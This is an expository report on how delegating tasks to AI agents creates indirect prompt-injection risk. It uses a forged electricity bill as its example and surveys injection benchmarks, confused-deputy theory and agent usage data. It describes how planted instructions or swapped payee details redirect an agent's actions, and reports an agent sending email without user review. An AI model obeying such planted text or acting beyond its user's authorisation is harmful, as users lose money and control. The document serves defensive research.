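# Delegating tasks to AI agents and the security assumptions this breaks

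## What a person hands over when delegating a task

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools, such as a file reader, an email client or a bank's payment service, and uses the results to choose its next step, until it has finished a task for a user. Delegating a task to an agent means giving it the authority to act and some of the decisions about how to act. A chatbot asked what a bill says returns text, which the user can ignore. But a user who asks an agent to pay the bill gives it the use of a bank account and leaves it to work out whom to pay and how much.

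The agent makes these leftover decisions using its runtime context, which is everything it reads while working, such as emails, files, web pages, tool results, and stored memory. This creates a security problem because other people write much of that material, and some of them want the agent to serve them instead of the person who delegated the task.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, runs. A program around the model assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a few facts about the machine, and finally the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output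 to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a message, which may report that the job is done or contain a question for the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle for agents in general, with an optional step of fetching documents from a database before reasoning.

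The prompt grows as the agent works, so a sentence the agent read at step two is still in the prompt at step forty, unless the program has compressed the history to save space. The calls also differ greatly in their stakes. Opening an email changes nothing, but the effects of a state-changing action, such as paying, sending or deleting, are often permanent.

### What "pay my latest electricity bill" leaves out

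*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "pay my latest electricity bill" to an agent connected to their email, files and bank account. The user has specified the action, paying, but not which bill, what amount, or which account should receive the money.

The agent might search the inbox for messages from the electricity company, find three, and open the bill attached to the newest one. It would then read the amount due, say $84.20, and the payee's account number, call the payment tool with those two values, and tell the user that it has paid. The payment is the only step that changes anything, and both of its values come from a document that the user did not write and perhaps never opened.

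The user also left some limits unstated. They would presumably not want the agent to pay a bill ten times the usual size without telling them, or to pay one that a direct debit has already covered. The scope of the task is the set of actions the user has authorised, whether explicitly or implicitly, and in ordinary requests most of it is implied.

Requests differ in how much they leave open. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark for testing defences, sort them into three degrees:

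- A **fully specified request** names the action and all its details. Their example asks the agent to change the user's address, and gives the new address in full.
- A **parameter-open request** names the action but leaves a detail, such as an amount or a payee, for the agent to read from outside content. Their example is a request to pay the bill in a named file.
- An **action-open request** leaves the action itself to outside content. Their example asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address.

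The electricity bill request is parameter-open, and slightly more open than the request that names the file, because the agent must also find the document. Ma and colleagues sorted their tasks by hand, and there are surely borderline cases. The distinction still matters in practice, because attacks in their tests succeeded far more often on action-open requests than on the others.

Weng and colleagues put the underlying idea formally. Let *q* be the user's request, and let *C_t* = (*c_1*, …, *c_t*) be the items of runtime context that the agent has observed before step *t* and that can influence a later decision. A task is context-dependent if its correct next action depends on that context as well as on the request:

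*a_t* = π(*q*, *C_t*)

Here *a_t* is the next action and π is the rule that leads from request and context to action. The word "correct" does most of the work in this definition. What an agent actually does always depends on what it has read. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's behaviour as a random draw,

*a_t* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr_{t−1}*, *M_t*),

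where *f* is the model, *p* the user's prompt, *Tr_{t−1}* the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M_t* the stored memory. That holds for every task, fully specified ones included. The difference lies in what ought to happen. When a user asks for $500 to go to a stated account, the right payment is the same whatever the agent reads on the way, so a defence can safely cut the link between context and payment. When a user asks for the latest electricity bill, the right payment changes whenever the bill changes. Cut the link there and the agent cannot do the job at all.

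Researchers disagree about which tasks count as context-dependent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used test environment in which one task is to pay a bill from a named file. By the formula above, that task is context-dependent because the file supplies the amount and the payee. Yet Weng and colleagues list the environment as having no context-dependent tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, give a reason for a narrower reading, which is that an agent can predict the whole sequence, reading the file and then sending money, before it opens anything. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks force the agent to revise its plan. The formula makes no exception for predictable sequences, and the broader reading seems better for security, since a thief who can choose the payee does not need to change the plan. On that reading, parameter-open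 and action-open requests are both context-dependent.

### How a false payee reaches the agent

Indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, is text that an attacker plants in content an agent will read, meant to make the agent act for the attacker. The attacker only needs to be able to write something the agent will later open, and needs no access to the agent or the user's account.

In the electricity example, an attacker might send a counterfeit bill, or tamper with the real one before the agent reads it, so that the payee line holds the attacker's account number. The agent then follows the same steps as before: it searches the inbox, opens the newest bill, reads an amount and an account number, and pays. The false number reaches the model just as the true one would have, as the output of a tool call at the end of the prompt. Weng and colleagues describe a variant in which the bill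 carries an added note asking for a second payment, presented as a service charge. The agent would make this payment with the same tool that the legitimate task requires, so checking which tools the agent uses would not reveal the attack.

In this notation, the attacker adds a payload *p* to one item of context, turning *c_j* into *c̃_j* = *c_j* ⊕ *p* and the whole context into *C̃_t*. (Here *p* is the planted text, not the user's prompt.) The attack succeeds when the resulting action, π(*q*, *C̃_t*), is no longer equivalent for the task to *a_t*, the action the clean context would have produced.

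An attacker can swap an account number without adding any command. Ma and colleagues call this parameter injection, and they are right to count it as an attack, since the user loses the money either way. It doesn't fit the common description of injection as an instruction hidden among data, as in David C's example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Honest documents are also full of commands, such as the instruction on a real electricity bill to pay a certain sum to a certain account by a certain date.

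For this reason Siu and colleagues object to definitions that treat any instruction found in outside data as an attack. The same line asking an agent to delete a file may be a clean-up that the user ordered or an act of sabotage. Under their definition, an indirect injection has occurred when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source *and* the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Their scheme treats external files as unauthenticated, so even the electricity company's honest request for payment meets the first condition. Paying the company still doesn't count as an injection, because it serves the user's task. The verdict therefore depends on the second condition, which requires a judgement about what the user wanted.

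Conventional software separates outside input from instructions more firmly than an AI agent does. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. There is no such guarantee with a language model, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Wang and colleagues similarly write that ordinary programs give different inputs separate interfaces, while an agent holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email in one context memory, separated by textual markers.

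Developers train models to respect those markers and to give a user's words more weight than a web page's. This training helps, but it produces a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of text more by its style than by its label.

Better labels alone would not protect the electricity payment. Even if a label established with certainty that the account number came from the bill, it would not reveal a fraudulent bill, because the bill is where the number should come from. Ma and colleagues observe that an agent cannot tell from a text alone whether an adversary wrote it. The agent needs something besides the text, such as a record of earlier payments, a check with the user, or an audit of the evidence behind each action like the one Weng and colleagues propose.

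### The confused deputy

A similar problem arose in computer security long before language models. In 1988, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told what he called a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A company called Tymshare offered the compiler to customers on a shared computer. The operators let it write files in its home directory so it could record statistics about its own use, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a customer named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

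The customer had no right to access that file, but used the compiler's right by naming the file. Hardy explained that this happened because the compiler "serves two masters", the company and the customer, and carries authority from each but has no way to keep the two apart.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) generalize the story in *Capability Myths Demolished*. A deputy is a program that must manage authorities from several sources, and a confused deputy is one that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. They stress that the compiler used legitimate access for the wrong purpose. They partly blame ambient authority, meaning authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through. Because the program does not select which authority it uses, it cannot tie an authority to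 a particular task.

Their remedy is the capability, a token that both points to a resource and grants access to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not point the compiler at it.

An agent with a connected bank account fits the old pattern well. The user granted its access, so that access is legitimate. The bank receives a valid request whether the account number came from the user's address book or from a forged bill. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can call. By default, none of them checks whether someone approved the specific payee and amount before letting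 a call through. With these defaults, giving an agent a payment tool comes close to approving in advance any payment it makes.

The analogy weakens once the deputy has to interpret requests. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so its programmers could, with some work, find every place where it opened a file and decide whose authority should apply there. The uncertainty was about which master the program was serving at a given moment, whereas with an agent, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), it is about what the master intended. If a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill, for example, it is clear whose money to use, but not whether the request covers a payment to a particular account. A table of permissions can't settle this because the user never specified it. The agent has to infer the answer, partly from documents that an attacker may have written.

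This also makes the classic remedy harder to apply. A user can give the agent a capability to pay one particular payee only if the user already knows the payee, and users delegate partly to avoid looking that up. The remedy works for a supplier already saved in the bank's list, but not for the first bill from a new one. With an action-open request, the user may not know which tools the agent will need either. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adapts capabilities to agents by tying each permission to a holder and a purpose, among other things, but someone still has to state the purpose narrowly enough to exclude the thief's account.

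David C concludes that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make attacks rarer and less damaging. This is an expert's argument, not a proof. It also applies only to the model, and David C's main advice is to surround the model with ordinary, predictable safeguards that limit what it can do.

### Three measures, and how one of them misleads

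Most studies of such safeguards report an attack success rate, the share of attacked test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. They usually also report utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, measured with or without an attack.

Studies count successful attacks differently, so their success rates may measure different things. Debenedetti and colleagues pair each user task with each attacker's goal in the same setting, which turns 97 tasks into 629 attacked cases. They count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and they credit the agent with a user's task under attack only if it finishes the task without any harmful side effect. Mellafe Zuvic counts an attack as successful as soon as the model attempts the forbidden call, even if a later check stops it.

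Over-defence means blocking content or actions that the task needs. It reduces utility, and Weng and colleagues also measure it more directly, as the share of attack-free cases in which a defence blocks at least one action the agent proposed.

An example with invented numbers shows why the attack success rate is not enough on its own. It compares three agents on 100 attack-free tasks and 100 attacked cases. The first has no defence, the second has a defence that blocks every action, and the third has a defence that tries to tell good actions from bad. The last column gives a combined score that Weng and colleagues use, which is the share of attacks that fail multiplied by the share of attack-free tasks completed.

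| Invented example | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 80% | 0.56 |
| Blocks every action | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Selective defence | 5% | 72% | 0.68 |

A defence that blocks every action, including legitimate payments, reduces the attack success rate to zero but makes the agent useless. The combined score reflects this, but it gives a percentage point of stopped attacks about the same weight as a percentage point of finished tasks, which may not suit someone whose savings are in the connected account.

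A utility score reveals over-defence only if the test tasks need outside content. A milder defence might let the agent act but discard everything it reads from outside. If the agent completed every fully specified request and none that needed outside content, a test with 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second would give the defence a 0% attack success rate and 90% utility, which looks excellent. With 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second, the same defence would score 10% on utility.

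Something similar happens with real defences. Li and colleagues built tasks in which outside content includes helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Two filters that screen incoming text for injections, ProtectAI and PIGuard, could not reliably distinguish these from planted instructions, and utility fell to nearly zero.

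## How people delegate to agents in practice

The usefulness that users lose when a defence discards outside content depends on how many of their requests are open, and direct counts of open requests are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from two large studies of a coding agent by the company that sells it, launch material and usage figures for two personal agents, and a laboratory study of 20 students.

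### Who makes which decisions

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classified each as planning (such as choosing the goal or deciding when the job is finished) or execution (such as picking the files to edit and writing the code), and attributed it to the person or to Claude.

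On average, people working with Claude made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight actions per prompt when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew their subject delegated more work per prompt. A typical novice's prompt led the agent to take about five actions, and a typical expert's led to about 12. Anthropic judged expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, so the gap may be due as much to precise instructions as to knowledge. A precise request can still delegate a lot. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules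 a script must enforce, which defines a correct result while leaving the code to Claude.

The classifier recorded who made each decision but not what the decision was based on, so Claude's 80% share of execution decisions doesn't show how many were open to attack. Claude might name a variable out of habit, pick a file to edit after reading the user's own code, or copy an installation command from a stranger's web page. The last of these most clearly lets an outsider influence the decision. The same limit applies to the roughly 30% of planning decisions that Claude made. Claude may have based many of them on the user's words alone, even though they look closer to action-open delegation.

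### How closely people watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from two sources. The first is whole sessions from a single product, Claude Code. The second is 998,481 individual tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents on its models. The API calls cover a far wider range of uses, but the researchers could not join them into sessions.

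Anthropic measured a turn in Claude Code from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic therefore thought that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes had contributed along with better models. The 99.9th percentile then fell slightly from mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

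The length of a turn shows only that nobody stepped in, not whether anyone was watching. People often call long turns unsupervised, but the user may have followed a 45-minute turn closely or been away from the screen.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

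That seems a fair account of programming, where a user can test the result and usually undo it. It applies poorly to payments, which may be final before anyone has read the screen. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic does not list suspicion of planted text among the common reasons. It uses the pattern to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic may well be right, but it sells the product, and it concedes that software is unusually easy to oversee in this way.

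On the API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks appeared to have some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and researchers who checked them by hand found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true levels are probably lower.

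The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, not tasks, so it can understate how many tasks involve an irreversible action. If an agent reads 124 documents and then sends one email in each task, only one call in 125 (0.8%) is irreversible, but every task ends with an action the user cannot undo.

### Agents with access to the inbox and the bank

A coding agent can spend much of its time in its user's own files, while a personal agent works in places like an inbox, where other people wrote most of the text. Two large companies released personal agents to the general public in September 2026.

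Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents an agent with its own virtual computer and browser in the cloud, which keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse connects to email, calendars, and financial, health and smart-home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. Users choose how much access it has to each one, such as whether it can send mail or only read it. It makes unprompted suggestions based on details the user may have mentioned once, and can turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list. It asks before sending an email or buying anything. A separate agent, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed.

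OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work similarly. They connect to Google, Microsoft and iCloud mail and calendars, and can send a summary each weekday morning of the day's appointments and the emails that need an answer (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も*, 2026). Between requests, a Dot looks for ways to be useful, which OpenAI calls proactive research. The tools it uses for this cannot send messages, change anything in the user's apps, or control a browser (IT之家, *OpenAI 发布 dots 智能助理*, 2026). Shivam's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot detected from the calendar that its user would be working through dinner, and suggested meals to order, with prices.

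Both companies let the agent read and suggest freely but require a check before it sends anything or spends money. When the agent must check is still changing. When OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, it said a Dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026). A Dot still checks before important actions, and users can add rules that allow, forbid or require approval for particular actions. It is hard to judge how far an earlier permission extends. For example, someone who approved October's electricity bill may or may not have meant to approve November's at twice the price.

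Memory raises a related difficulty, since whatever an agent stores later becomes part of its runtime context. Meta says users can tell Muse to forget specific things. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, a Dot's user can ask it not to use a piece of information but cannot delete individual memories, and has to delete the whole Dot to clear them. A false detail in memory could therefore be awkward to remove.

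Published examples of requests to these agents tend to be open. Meta's examples for the UK launch in November include chasing refunds, renewing car insurance and managing school calendars, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). "Renew my car insurance" names the action, but the insurer and price depend on what the agent finds. Managing a school calendar is closer to action-open, because the school's emails determine what needs doing. Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills* reports that OpenAI's examples include finding out why a household bill has gone up and looking for a cheaper deal. OpenAI also plans to give each Dot an email address, so that a user can forward a supplier's quote and ask for a comparison. Much of the text in such a request would come from the supplier. Companies choose these examples to promote their products,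 so they are not a representative sample of use.

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's AI agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that roughly a quarter of users were using it daily and over 25% had shopped with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show more modest active use a few weeks after launch, with over 3 million people a week giving Muse at least one prompt and over 4 million using it in some way. This suggests that about a million people a week used it without asking it for anything, perhaps by reading its suggestions.

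Less information is available about Dots. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, but gives no separate figure for Dots.

Many Muse users seem willing to connect their bank accounts. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports Zuckerberg's statement that Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, had not seen such activity with its connector on any other service. CNA's *What’s an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, however, reports that Singapore's authorities advised people in November to avoid giving personal agents access to banking, government or healthcare accounts.

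Users differ in how much they delegate to agents. Chris Franco, an entrepreneur featured in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, lets agents search his Gmail for receipts so that he can cancel subscriptions, but thinks it unwise to give them a credit card without limits. Lynette Owens, a consumer education expert, would let an agent compare deals but make the purchase herself.

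### What users regret

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, looked for such lines in a controlled setting. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can edit files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, and none had used OpenClaw. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales. The averages on three of them were:

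| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 remarked on this, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation. A milder case came up in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had also written a file to their folder.

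Whether users want an agent to ask first depends on more than the stakes. Submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, yet few wanted the agent to ask first in that task, because it only named the file and the student could check it before submitting. A poor recommendation is just as easy to ignore. Once an email reaches a professor, however, the student cannot undo it, and someone else has seen it. Pochampally and colleagues therefore conclude that users will often tolerate imperfect output but not unauthorised action that is irreversible or visible to others.

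The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The students rated the output highly on the other four tasks, so they had few flaws to tolerate. The email task also had the lowest success score, which may explain some of the lost trust but much less of the demand to be asked first. All the students did the tasks in the same order, with one version of one agent that happens to send email without a preview. The researchers also chose the tasks, so the study cannot show what students would delegate on their own.

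"Unauthorised" is hard to apply here too. The assignment was to draft *and send* an email, and one student admitted having told OpenClaw to send it. That student still wanted to review the email first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The request was parameter-open, in that the agent had to work out the text from meeting notes and project files. Explicit permission for an action does not always extend to the details the agent fills in.

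The students wanted an agent to ask before each purchase, but they were all beginners, and it is unclear whether this wish fades with practice. Claude Code's users loosen their control as they gain experience. Muse's shoppers don't settle the question, because Muse already asks them before each purchase.

### The missing count of open requests

Almost all of this evidence comes from programming or from vendors, and much of it from both. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. The study of 400,000 sessions also leaves out non-interactive use, in which no one exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says this use makes up a substantial share of activity, and people presumably monitor it least.

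Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 13% of the stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. This is the closest thing to a count of open requests, but because it is a share of stops, it excludes the cases that matter most for security, where the agent fills in a missing detail without asking. For example, a user might leave out a payee and the agent might take one from an email.

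A better count would start from a random sample of requests to both personal and coding agents, including unattended runs. Raters would mark each request as fully specified, parameter-open or action-open before seeing what the agent did. Two raters should mark some of the same requests to measure how often they disagree. They surely would at times, because a request like "pay Anna the usual" looks open, but the user's records may show the amount.

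The raters would then trace the important details of each state-changing action, such as the recipient and the amount, to their source. A detail might come from the user's words, stored memory, a file the user wrote, or someone else's text. This would give the share of requests in which someone else's text legitimately supplied part of an action. A defence that ignores such text would break those requests. It would also help to record whether the user saw each detail before it took effect, and to ask some users afterwards whether they had meant to allow the action.

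Much of the necessary data probably already exists. Muse keeps an audit trail of everything it has done, and Dots now have a screen that lists their finished work. Anthropic's classifier lists the decisions in a session and attributes each one to the person or to Claude, so it could also record where the information behind each decision came from.

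## What security studies assume about the task

Security researchers lack data on what users actually ask for, so they have had to write the requests themselves, mostly choosing ones whose outcome a program can check. That choice made the first tests possible, but it also introduced several assumptions about delegation that real requests often break.

### How the older tests are built

Three tests from 2024 set the pattern. Each combines a user's task, an attacker's planted instruction, a set of tools and a score.

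Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, wrote 17 user requests with GPT-4's help. Each needs one tool that fetches outside content, such as patients' reviews of a dentist. They also wrote 62 attacker instructions, 30 to harm the user directly (by moving money, for example) and 32 to steal data. Putting every instruction into every tool's result gave 17 × 62 = 1,054 cases. Each test begins as if the agent had already called the right tool, gives it the poisoned result, and records what it does next, so the agent never carries out the whole task. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the attacker in 24% of the cases where it gave a usable answer.

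*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covered a wider range, comparing several types of attack and defence across ten scenarios. It is less clear how much work its agents do, because Li and colleagues count one step per task, while Wang and colleagues list the benchmark as multi-step.

In AgentDojo, the agent carries out the whole task. Debenedetti and colleagues built working imitations of an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent's tool calls change the stored data, and a fixed program then checks whether the user's task or the attacker's goal has been achieved. They decided against using a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so researchers can plant text where the agent will read it.

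AgentDojo is still the common benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a version with over 900 pairings of user task and attacker's goal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare 13 models from six providers. AgentDojo's designers always meant others to add tasks, attacks and defences, and both AgentDyn and AutoDojo follow its structure.

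### Six assumptions

These tests rest, to varying degrees, on six assumptions. Each made testing easier.

1. The request fixes the action. If the user asks for a payment, the right outcome contains that payment, and a few lines of code can check for it. This is mostly true of AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues labelled 57 of its tasks, and 53 name the action, although 36 of those leave a detail to outside content. An older test, ToolEmu, did study underspecified requests, but it used a language model to simulate the tools and grade the results. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this unsuitable for studying injections, which might fool the simulator as well.

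2. Outside text holds no legitimate instructions. A researcher can then treat any outside instruction that the agent obeys as a success for the attacker, without working out what the user would have wanted. A defence that ignores every outside command also loses nothing. AgentDojo departs from this in a few tasks, such as one that asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice.

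3. The planted text reads like a command unrelated to the task. Researchers can therefore pair any attack with any request, and they can easily recognise success, since nobody who asks about a dentist's reviews wants their front door unlocked. The assumption leaves out the false account number on an electricity bill, which sits exactly where a true one should be. All five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed relied on ready-made attack templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they collected already used automated optimisation.

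4. Someone can list the necessary permissions before work starts. A known sequence of calls gives a known list of tools, which suits defences that choose the agent's tools from the request alone. The list fails when a need appears midway. In one AgentDyn scenario, the bank emails a one-time code to confirm any transfer over $500, so an agent with only a payment to make suddenly has to read the inbox.

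5. Whatever arrives as the user's turn is trustworthy. InjecAgent and AgentDojo put their planted text only in what tools return, which gives a clean line between victim and attacker. But users paste in text that other people wrote. The line may also blur when an agent stops to ask a question: Ma and colleagues cite the ASPI study's finding that agents seeking clarification are much more susceptible to injection.

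6. Harm means that an attacker achieved a goal. The test then needs only one yes-or-no check per attack. Suppose an agent finds three honest bills and pays the wrong one. The user has lost money, but AgentDojo would record a failed task, just as it would if the agent had done nothing.

### What the audits counted

Wang and colleagues collected 78 papers published up to October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences. They also examined five benchmarks, which were the three tests above plus BIPIA and OpenPI, two tests of language models on text alone. They concluded that none of the five benchmarks had any context-dependent tasks, and that 34 of the 41 defences could not do such tasks. Both conclusions seem too strong, although the gap they describe is real.

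The count of zero conflicts with their own list of context-dependent tasks. That list includes filling in a detail from an earlier result, acting only if some condition holds, calculating from what the agent has read, and following instructions that the user has pointed to. AgentDojo has an example of each:

- paying the bill in a named file
- booking a Paris hotel only if its rating is above 4
- finding the highest-rated hotel and emailing its details to the user's wife
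- doing everything on the user's online to-do list

The older benchmarks seem to have had very few action-open tasks and no attacks designed around a task's openness. Ma and colleagues label only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks as action-open, and one of those four is only an instruction to read a web page.

Wang and colleagues reached the figure of 34 by judging each defence's design, and ran only a few of the defences themselves. They failed the 34 because these defences follow only the user's prompt and ignore any authority that the prompt passes to another source. This is a fair description of a defence that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything, but it fits less well for a filter that deletes suspicious sentences, which may leave the amount on an honest bill untouched. Their table also marks a handful of the 34 as able to do context-dependent tasks with a person's help.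 The figure is probably about right for action-open requests that an agent handles alone, and too high for parameter-open ones.

Li and colleagues looked at the agent's plan instead, which is how they arrived at 6 AgentDojo tasks out of 97. They also compared the average size of a task in each test, including their own AgentDyn:

| Test | Tools available | Steps | Applications involved |
|---|---|---|---|
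| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Longer tasks are not necessarily more open, but they do give an agent more chances to meet something that the request didn't mention.

### What AgentDyn changes

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, split evenly among shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and daily life. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and to follow at least one legitimate instruction from an outside source, such as clicking a link to accept an invitation. The environment also responds to the agent's actions. For example, if the agent fills in a form to request an invoice, a new email arrives with the invoice attached.

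Li and colleagues also object to where AgentDojo puts its planted text. In one case, it is in the main text of a web page belonging to Dora, whom the user wants to invite to Slack. Dora has no reason to attack anyone, so a defence cannot distinguish her instructions from an intruder's. On AgentDyn's web pages, planted text appears only in advertising space, which outsiders can buy. This placement is more realistic for most attackers, but it also gives defences a helpful clue and leaves out attackers who have broken into the page itself.

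In tests by Li and colleagues, agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected came up, such as a request for a one-time code. Because this would have ended many runs early, the researchers told the agents to finish every task without asking. That is understandable in a test with no user to answer, but it removes what may be the safest response to an open request, so the results describe agents that have to guess.

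### Open requests and unpredictable steps

The literature often conflates what a request leaves open with whether the agent can plan the task's steps in advance. Li and colleagues call all 60 of their tasks dynamic because the agent has to replan. Ma and colleagues classify the same 60 by what the request leaves for outside content to determine, and count 18 as fully specified, 30 as parameter-open and 12 as action-open.

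Both can be right. One AgentDyn user asks the agent to change a shopping password, and gives the new password. The request leaves nothing open. But the shop may demand a code from the user's inbox before it accepts the change, and the agent can't know this when it starts. Paying the bill in a named file is the reverse case, since the agent can predict both steps but not the payee. The two properties give four kinds of task:

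| | Agent can plan the steps | Agent must replan |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully specified** | Change my address to the one I give here | Change my password to the one I give here (the shop then asks for a code) |
| **Open** | Pay the bill in this file | Do what John's email asks |

A defence that holds the agent to its first plan would block the password change, even though no outside text influences the choice of new password. The same defence might allow the bill payment with a thief's account number in it, because the plan never changed. Poor utility on AgentDyn therefore shows that a defence handles surprises badly, but doesn't by itself show that it handles open requests badly. Good utility on predictable tasks is little evidence that the details were safe.

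The count of 18 is only a rough guide. Ma and colleagues warn that others might label some tasks differently, and some of their labels are easy to question. They label a request to refund some shoes if their rating is below 4.0 as fully specified, even though the rating decides whether the agent should act at all. They give the same label to a request to buy two more of last month's T-shirt, even though only the order history identifies the shirt. Still, the password change is enough to show that the two properties differ.

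### The case for simple tests

Early researchers had to establish that attacks worked at all, and requests that left out details made this harder to test. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the attackers' instructions, about 30% lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency in which to sell some bitcoin. The agent then had to ask for more information, so the attack failed without the agent resisting it. The researchers filled in the missing details by hand; otherwise, agents would have looked safer than they were. Hofer and colleagues describe a similar control in AgentDojo, where researchers can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to check that it is able to carry it out.

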